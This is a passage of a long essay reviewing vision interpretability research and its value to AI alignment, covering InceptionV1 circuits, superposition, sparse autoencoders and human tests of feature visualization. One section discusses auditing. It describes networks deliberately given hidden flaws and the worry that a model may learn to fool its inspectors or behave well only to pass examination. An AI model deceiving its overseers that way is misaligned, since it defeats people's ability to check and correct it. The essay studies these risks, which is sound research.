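# Whether Vision Interpretability Still Earns Its Place in Alignment Research

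## What is vision interpretability, and why did alignment researchers begin with it?

Vision interpretability is the study of the inner workings of neural networks that take in or produce images. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and its developers mostly do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts and how they interact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

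Those aims matter to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Most of their interpretability work is now on language models, but much of the early work was on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers focused especially on InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014.

### From pixels to a label

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which the team built for that year's ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

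A photograph of a husky enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small templates, each seven pixels square, across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under a template by that template's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). The unit that does this calculation is a neuron, and its output is its activation. The network applies the same template across the whole picture, which is called convolution, so researchers usually treat the neurons that share a template as one neuron and ask where in the picture it fires.

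Each later layer repeats the procedure on the outputs of the layer before. An early layer, mixed3b, has 480 neurons on a grid of 28 by 28 positions, and the last such layer has 1,024 neurons on a 7 by 7 grid. As the grid gets coarser, the neurons respond to larger and more complicated things. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) traces the progression from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. The paper is named after a technique in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until a chosen neuron fires strongly. The resulting image suggests what the neuron responds to.

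At the end the network averages each of the 1,024 neurons over the grid and computes from the averages one score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the husky score is 1 higher than the Eskimo dog score, the network gives husky about 2.7 times the probability it gives Eskimo dog. The whole computation uses 22 layers and, based on the layer sizes Szegedy and colleagues report, about 6.8 million weights.

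### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes neurons in the layer mixed3b that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. In this simple case, one neuron represents one feature. More generally, the paper treats a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

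Researchers use the word "feature" constantly but have not fully settled what it means. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still counted what a feature is among the field's most significant open questions.

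Features connected by weights form a circuit. InceptionV1, for example, has a circuit for detecting dog heads. Over three layers, it maintains two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Negative weights between the pathways let each suppress the other, which sharpens the contrast. Neurons in the next layer take input from both, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find this structure, because training could have produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that fires at any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also note that more direct connections bypass the two pathways, so this account covers only part of what the network does with dog heads.

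Many neurons are hard to interpret this way. One in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows that it detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not a subtle property they share. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

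The leading hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

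When five features are arranged as the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring features lie 72 degrees apart. If one is active, a neuron that reads its neighbour picks up a false signal of about 0.31 of full strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). The two corners further away give negative readings, which ReLU sets to zero. If features are rarely active together, the false signals seldom add up, and the network can filter them out. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

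Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this would generalize to real networks. Olah and colleagues had earlier seen something similar in InceptionV1, where a car feature is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained small language models in a way that ruled out superposition, and still found neurons with mixed meanings. Their explanation is that training reduces prediction error, and giving a neuron more than one meaning can lower that error. For example, suppose a network has one on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely things comes next. If the neuron fires for only one of them, the average error (measured as cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

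### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap across neurons, a researcher needs some way to pull them apart. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active features out of many. Let $x$ be the list of activations in one layer. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

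$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

and training minimizes

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activations into a longer list $f(x)$, with one entry for each candidate feature. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a pattern to look for, the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ shift the baseline, and ReLU sets a feature to zero if its pattern is too weak. The decoder then approximates the original activations. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the baseline. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE that split 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

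The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. It keeps the SAE faithful to the network under study. The second term penalizes the sum of all the feature strengths, which pushes most entries of $f(x)$ to zero for any given input. Without this penalty, an SAE with enough spare features could copy its input perfectly and explain nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The SAE could still lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of every direction.

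Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely on language models, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied them to that older image model. One neuron in the layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each curve, and a third that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third was an artifact of the SAE. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and selected its examples, so it shows that SAEs can work on an image model, but not how often. SAE training uses sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, so it doesn't guarantee that a person can make sense of a feature. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this proxy fails when optimized hard enough.

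### Image models built like language models

InceptionV1 has an older design than today's language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which is much closer to them. It cuts an image into square patches (196 for an image of InceptionV1's size and patches 16 pixels wide) and turns each patch into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with each word or piece of a word. Both kinds of model then pass these lists through alternating blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions, and blocks of ordinary neurons process each position separately. The model adds each block's output to a running total called the residual stream. The two kinds of model differ mainly in their inputs and outputs. A language model reads items from a fixed vocabulary and predicts the next one, while the vision transformer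 reads continuous colour values and, in its original form, outputs a class. InceptionV1 has neither attention nor a residual stream. Its design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from data. The difference also affects interpretability. Elhage and colleagues point out that ReLU acts on each neuron of a convolutional network separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has nothing comparable, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

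### The case for reading a network before it acts

The alignment argument for this work is that if people can understand a network, they may recognise a dangerous one before it does any harm. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the fullest early version of this argument. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote the post as his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who at the time led the Clarity team, the interpretability group at the AI company OpenAI. Olah replied that it was a pretty accurate description of his views.

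The first use in that account is auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers would examine what it had learned, and if it was pursuing a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Olah also hoped that engineers who understood their models would design them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and that trainers could reward a model for how it reached its answers as well as for the answers themselves. The post warns that a model rewarded this way may learn to fool its inspectors. The last hope was "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to predict, never let it act, and study its internals for what it had learned about the world. Olah thought this approach was unlikely to compete with systems that act.

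To measure progress on auditing, the Clarity team played a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance by making it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The change provided ground truth because the first researcher knew what it was independently of the tools being tested. Researchers now call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

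Hubinger said the auditing argument holds as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. That condition excludes the case many alignment researchers fear most, a system that behaves well only to get past its examiners. An altered image classifier does not reproduce this case, because it has no stake in the result.

None of this reasoning is specific to images. Image classifiers came first largely because the people making the argument already knew how to look inside them. Olah had worked on feature visualization and on DeepDream, an earlier way of making a network's inner responses visible. The project also looked feasible to Olah because InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker classifier from 2012. This suggested that models might form cleaner concepts as they improved, until they reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would become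 alien. Daniel Filan, in a later review beneath Hubinger's post, found this evidence weak. Filan argued that classifiers may appear to use humanlike concepts, but that it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. Filan also doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would scale.

*Zoom In*, published four months after the post, stated the scientific side of the bet as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied and understood. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues labelled all three speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that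 the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

For alignment, universality is the most important of the three claims. The first two could be true of InceptionV1 and still interest only people who care about InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues argued that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it is mostly false, they would do better to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society. Olah and colleagues called their evidence in 2020 anecdotal, and all of it came from image models. Curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, turned up in four image classifiers of different design. A couple of such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs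 of places instead of objects.

### Three uses that are easy to confuse

People who defend or attack vision interpretability on alignment grounds may have quite different uses for it in mind. One use is as a testbed, where researchers develop a method on an image model because it is convenient, then apply the method to the systems they worry about. The auditing game is an example of this use. The value of such work depends only on whether the method still works on those systems, not on whether the image model is interesting in itself.

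Studying image models can also reveal general facts about how neural networks organise themselves. Universality and superposition would be two examples. These findings can apply to language models even when the tools used to discover them do not. Feature visualization works by changing pixels a tiny amount at a time, and words can't be changed that way, but a language model's features might still form circuits like the ones that recognise dog heads in image models.

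Some image models are part of the risky system itself. A vision-language model takes in images and text, and an agent built on one may act on screenshots or camera images. If the danger comes partly from visual input, someone has to understand the visual part of the system, even if it is hard to study and teaches little about anything else.

An argument about one use often doesn't apply to the others. Critics are right that a dog classifier from 2014 will not scheme against its developers, but this is only a reason not to treat the classifier as a dangerous component, which nobody proposed. Advocates make the opposite mistake when they point out that leading AI systems now accept images. That is a reason to study the visual parts of those systems, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should spend another year on InceptionV1.

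## What can be checked in an image model by looking?

A testbed is useful only if researchers can tell when a method has given them a wrong answer. The claim that a neuron detects curves could be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the neuron might detect clocks, which contain curves. The best argument for image models is that they give researchers several independent ways to catch such a mistake.

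Most people can tell at a glance whether a picture contains a curve. Experimenters who draw the picture themselves also know the curve's angle, because they set it. Some image models have a known correct output, such as a copy of the picture they receive, so researchers can measure their error. Much less of this checking is possible with text. A writer can make a sentence more sarcastic, but nobody can make it exactly a tenth more sarcastic without changing anything else.

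### Building a picture that excites a neuron

Feature visualization relies on the human eye. A program can work out how much a neuron's activation would change if any one pixel value rose slightly. The list of these sensitivities, one for each pixel value, is the gradient. As Google Research describes, the program starts from random noise and uses these sensitivities to adjust the picture a little at a time:

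$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. $R(x)$ is a penalty on pictures that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

For an active neuron in the first layer, the gradient of $a(x)$ is the neuron's template, so the program gradually adds the template to the noise. Deeper in the network, ReLUs switch on and off as the pixels change, so the gradient depends on the picture and the program has to recompute it at every step.

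The penalty is essential. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show that without it, maximizing the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, produces what they call a rubbish example, a picture that excites the output but doesn't look like a pepper. Researchers avoid this by blurring the picture between steps, penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting the whole picture slightly at random so that no pattern depends on exact alignment. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such methods, which together made the pictures much easier to recognise.

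Olah and colleagues argue that a feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished picture is there to make the neuron fire more. Photographs alone can't do this, because a neuron that fires at clocks might be responding to the round rim, the numerals or the hands. The penalty weakens the argument a little, because the picture's smoothness comes from the researcher's choices and the rubbish examples excite the network too. A visualization therefore shows something that excites the neuron, selected from the things people can recognise. Researchers have since tested how much such pictures help people predict what a neuron will do.

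The method works on pixels because they are continuous. If raising a red value from 0.50 to 0.51 helps, the program can make that change, and the result is still a picture. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because no word is a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and a program can climb the gradient on those, but it will usually end up at a list that matches no word. The program could instead swap whole words, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten words. The gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will help, because it describes small changes and a swap is a large one.

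### Curves drawn to order

The most thorough study of this kind is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which examines ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. The team chose them as a test case for a wider dispute. Most researchers accepted that image models contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. The team expected the study to take a week, but it took months.

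"Curve Detectors" focuses on one neuron, 3b:379, and first examines its responses to photographs. Many of the images that activated it most strongly were clocks. To find out why, the researchers split the neuron's value before ReLU into exact contributions from the neurons in the layer below. Visualizing these contributions showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the images.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many images that excited the neuron were labelled "no curve". When the team looked at the contributions for those images, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and they suggested that the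 neuron was better than a person at spotting curves. They may be right, but the labels were supposed to test the team's reading of the neuron, and here the team was using another of its own tools to overrule them. Weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of its output. The team attributed the remaining 45 per cent, a large share to explain away, to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images.

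Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. The team wrote a program that renders a curve $s_{\theta,r}$ with any orientation $\theta$ and radius $r$, then measured how each neuron responded. For a fixed radius, the response of neuron $i$ at each angle gives its tuning curve:

$$T_i(\theta) = \frac{a_i(s_{\theta,r}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The constants $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on ordinary photographs, so $T_i$ measures how unusual the response is. Some simple drawings produced responses as high as 24 standard deviations above the mean. Each neuron's response peaks around its preferred angle, and as it weakens, the next neuron's response grows. When the responses are plotted around a circle, with distance from the centre showing strength, the ten curves look like the petals of a flower.

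The experimenters could also change one property at a time. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. They then replaced the curves with angles made of two straight lines. The neurons responded when either line ran in the direction of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. Each time the experimenters rounded the corner further, the strongest response grew. So the neurons prefer curves, but they also respond weakly to straight edges that run in the right direction.

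Changes in angle or curvature too small for a person to notice could move a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the detectors are fragile, and they saw the same problem in neurons as early as the second layer. Finding this kind of fragility takes controlled drawings rather than a gallery of photographs, because drawings that produce very different activations can look the same to a person.

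The test also works on newer models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used the same circular plots on SAE features from the second layer of a vision transformer. Each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle.

### Weights written by hand

To explain how a network computes a neuron's response, researchers need to know more than what the neuron responds to. For the curve detectors, they could read much of the explanation from the weights. The first layers detect small edges, later neurons join these into lines and short curves, and the neurons in mixed3b join those into full curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive weights trace the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces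 of curve along the expected path of the whole curve.

The full circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, but many of its neurons are approximately rotated copies of each other, so anyone who understands one orientation mostly understands the others. This symmetry reduces the amount to explain to about a thousand numbers.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuit by rebuilding it with weights they set themselves instead of training. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes the work as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The handmade detectors responded to the same drawn curves much like the originals across a range of angles and radii, but they handled colour and texture less well. When the handmade neurons replaced the originals in InceptionV1,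 the network mostly recovered its performance.

Setting a curve detector's weights by hand is a far harder test of an explanation than giving a neuron a plausible name, because a vague story about lines becoming curves doesn't specify the weights. But an engineer could build a working curve detector without ever having seen InceptionV1, so the important result is that the handwritten neurons respond like the original ones. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than showing that both compute their responses in the same way. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in the original circuit whose role they don't understand.

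The circuit is small, making up about 0.7 per cent of InceptionV1's weights. Yet in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said it was probably the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood. The biggest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of parameters.

Researchers can also check an explanation by breaking part of the network and seeing whether it fails as expected. Olah reports that when the team removed the dog-head circuit's detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

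### A gap that predicted a feature

The ten curve neurons don't cover the circle evenly. The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, although Cammarata and colleagues say elsewhere in the same article that the family spans all orientations. They thought neurons responding to two different curves helped fill the gaps.

The missing detectors may instead exist in superposition, without neurons of their own. Gorton tested this in the 2024 study by training the SAE for mixed3b, with eight times as many features as neurons, on activations from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Nothing in the training specified curves or angles. Gorton then showed the network the same kind of drawn curves that had produced the original plots. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, responding to angles at which no single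 neuron did.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by whether its features make sense to a person. A long list of features will nearly always contain some that do, so a few good examples prove little. Here the expectation came from a plot published four years earlier, and the SAE could have failed to meet it, for example by copying the ten neurons and leaving the gaps empty.

The comparison also depended on everyone studying exactly the same network. Gorton found that a newer software version of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalization step. This small change significantly altered the model's behaviour, and Gorton corrected it before running the tests.

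The filled gaps may not show that the network has a separate feature for each angle. An SAE with plenty of spare features might divide a continuous range of angles into finer slices either way. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that this happened. They used an SAE variant that gives each feature a small block of directions instead of a single one, so a feature has both a strength and a position within its block. One block stayed active for curves at every angle, and the position within it moved around a closed loop as the curve turned.

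They gave this block 16 dimensions, many more than a simple circle needs, and measured how it used them. Let $m(\theta)$ be the block's contribution when the curve has orientation $\theta$. Because turning a curve through 360 degrees returns it to where it started, $m(\theta)$ can be written as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = c + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

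The vectors $c$, $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are constants. The first wave, $\omega = 1$, distinguishes every orientation and accounts for 59 per cent of the variation. The second accounts for 18 per cent, and the third, which repeats every 120 degrees, accounts for 12 per cent. The second wave repeats every 180 degrees, so it treats a curve and its upside-down version alike. This may explain the older puzzle of why some families of curve neurons respond to both.

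Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features come from the SAE, not from the network. On this view, Gorton's SAE recovered information about the missing angles that no single neuron carried, but it didn't discover separate missing detectors. This seems the safer reading of the 2024 result.

Their own method also assumes that features occupy small regions with several dimensions. It did well on artificial data built that way, recovering 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each known factor, against about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Using drawn curves lets researchers know what went into the network, but not whether to describe what happens next as one loop or as thirty detectors. Still, the dispute is unusually precise, because both sides can run the same stimuli through the same layer and compare the results.

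The approach extends to newer models and to properties other than curves. Fel and colleagues also studied DINOv3, a recent image model trained without human labels. They rendered twelve objects in the 3D program Blender while moving a simulated sun around and above them. One block in DINOv3 tracked the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun. The renderer supplies the correct value, which is hard to judge reliably by eye.

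### Tasks with a known answer

Even when a photograph is correctly labelled "husky", nobody knows what probability a perfect classifier would give that label. It might give husky 70 per cent and Eskimo dog 25, or it might give husky 99. The same problem arises in language models at every word. After "She opened the", the training text contains one continuation, and no one knows what probability an ideal model would give to "door". A researcher can find that some component makes "door" more likely and judge this sensible, but can't say whether it raises the probability by the right amount.

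Some image models don't have this problem. An image autoencoder, such as the one in the image generator Stable Diffusion, compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it, so its target is the exact original picture. Other networks, such as neural radiance fields (NeRFs), store a single 3D scene in their weights and output what is at a given position, including its colour. If a researcher builds the scene in modelling software and trains the network on rendered views, the 3D model contains the correct answer at any point, however complicated the scene.

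When the target output is known, researchers can measure how much each part of the network reduces or increases the error. They could also create text tasks with known answers, such as compressing and rebuilding sentences, but they would usually be studying a model built to make their research easier. Image autoencoders and scene networks already have known targets, and people built them for other reasons.

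This is a good argument for studying certain image models, but it doesn't apply to InceptionV1, which is a classifier. It also needs a qualification for autoencoders, because compressing a picture loses some detail and nobody knows the best reconstruction that a code of a given length allows. When a pixel comes out wrong, the network may have made a mistake, or the code may have been too short to store that detail.

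### How much of the work does the human eye do?

Image features may look easy to understand partly because people are extremely good at making sense of pictures. Someone shown a swirl of colour with a few whisker-like lines will see whiskers. Some of the apparent clarity may therefore come from the viewer, and it could disappear in a model whose features don't match anything people perceive.

The objection most weakens judgements made by eye. The penalties in feature visualization favour pictures that people can recognise, and people then name what they see. Researchers may also succeed mainly with neurons that suit this approach. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. The early layers contain only 1,056 neurons, so by his estimate the team understood about a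 quarter of the neurons in later layers.

Even so, looking can reveal things that people didn't expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, which helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. It contrasts them with curve detectors, which biologists had already found in animals. Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he had never heard anyone predict such neurons. The team was confused by them at first and worked out their function later, which is evidence against the idea that viewers find only what they already have in mind. But people could see this pattern once they knew about it, and no one can tell how many other patterns are invisible to them.

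Controlled stimuli are more reliable, because comparing an activation with a known angle doesn't depend on eyesight. They revealed that the curve detectors were fragile even though the drawings looked identical to people. But human perception still influences what experimenters choose to vary. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b, 4a:406, looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which no set of flat curves would have revealed. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature that detects L-shaped corners only when the corner lines up with the model's grid of patches. People don't see in patches, so an experimenter might vary the corner's shape and colour but not its position, and would then miss the dependence on the grid.

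The objection doesn't apply to known outputs, since a program can compare two pixels without anyone looking at them. But researchers can't tell from a correct output how the network produced it, because two autoencoders could produce identical pictures in different ways. To have a known fact about a network's internals, researchers generally have to put it there themselves, as in the auditing game, and they can do that with a language model too.

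## How well do visual checks hold up when they are tested?

A visual check usually ends with a researcher naming what a neuron responds to, such as curves, whiskers or the tops of cups. Since 2020, several groups have tested whether these checks give people true beliefs about a network. Most use a method from the psychology of perception, in which participants study pictures that excite a neuron, then predict something the experimenters can measure, such as which of two new photographs will excite it more. Participants who have learned nothing from the pictures will do no better than guessing.

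### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on neurons in the middle of a network, InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that excited a neuron strongly and nine that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The example images were either synthetic ones from feature visualization or ImageNet photographs.

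Ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. People who knew these networks well did no better than others. Neurons selected for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier to judge than random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples make the technique look better than it is.

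Synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs, the simplest alternative. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images, which seems right for a photo classifier. A bigger weakness is that both new photographs came from the extreme ends of the neuron's range, because the experimenters wanted the best performance possible. Even so, the team admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

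### Covering part of a picture

This experiment did not test the stronger claim that a synthetic image shows what causes a neuron to fire. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the neuron will respond when that cause is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 323 crowd workers, again with InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a square hiding a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the neuron's activation most and the other where it did so least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more, so guessing would again give 50 per cent accuracy.

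Participants were right about 67 per cent of the time when guided by synthetic images, and about as often when guided by photographs or a mixture of the two. With no examples they were right 60 per cent of the time, and a simple rule of keeping the main object visible scored 63 per cent. Feature visualization therefore added only about seven percentage points to what people could guess from the photograph itself, and it had no measurable advantage over example photographs in showing causes.

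Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better, so inattentive participants don't explain the low scores. The squares may be part of the problem, because they all had the same size and shape. A participant might correctly identify the whiskers but find that neither square neatly covered them.

### Newer and larger models

Olah had hoped that models would form cleaner concepts as they improved. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) looked for this trend in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the earlier two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine models, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The largest model had 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1, and some models had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

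With photographs as examples, people scored around 80 per cent for every model, against 50 per cent for guessing. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs throughout. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs scored slightly lower. These scores are evidence against Olah's hope, but the test covered single neurons, so it would miss any clear features that a newer model spreads across many.

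The task also allows people to succeed by elimination. If the images that excite a neuron least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can pick the other without knowing what the neuron detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which should have given people almost no information. Participants still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

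Measuring each model from its own starting point reverses their order in the 2023 study. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the vision transformer 80, but ResNet-50 gained 23 points over its baseline and the vision transformer more than 26. The 2023 results could therefore hide an improvement of a few points in newer models, but probably not a large one. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images doesn't depend on elimination. In one version of their experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed a single exciting image and no unexciting ones, and the score was still higher with photographs, at 73 per cent compared with 64 for synthetic images.

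### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues then built two tests with no wrong answer to eliminate and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which developers train broadly so that others can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

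To avoid polysemantic neurons, the team trained an SAE on the final layer of each model's image encoder. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three SAE features that mattered most to how the model classified it, which gave nearly 6,000 features across the six models. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it fired. A program made the heatmaps by hiding random parts of each photograph and recording how the feature's response changed.

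The localizability test asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. The experimenters compared the click with that photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels cooler than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share cooler than the map's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

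A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. If 70 per cent of the pixels are cooler than average, a click on a pixel hotter than 94 per cent of the others scores 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a click at a random position would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels cooler than average. That is 0.4 in this example, so the scale slightly underrates features that fire in a small area.

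In the nameability test, which the team calls semanticity, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the feature fired most. The team used CLIP to measure this match, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Across both tests, the team analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

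| Model | Training | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
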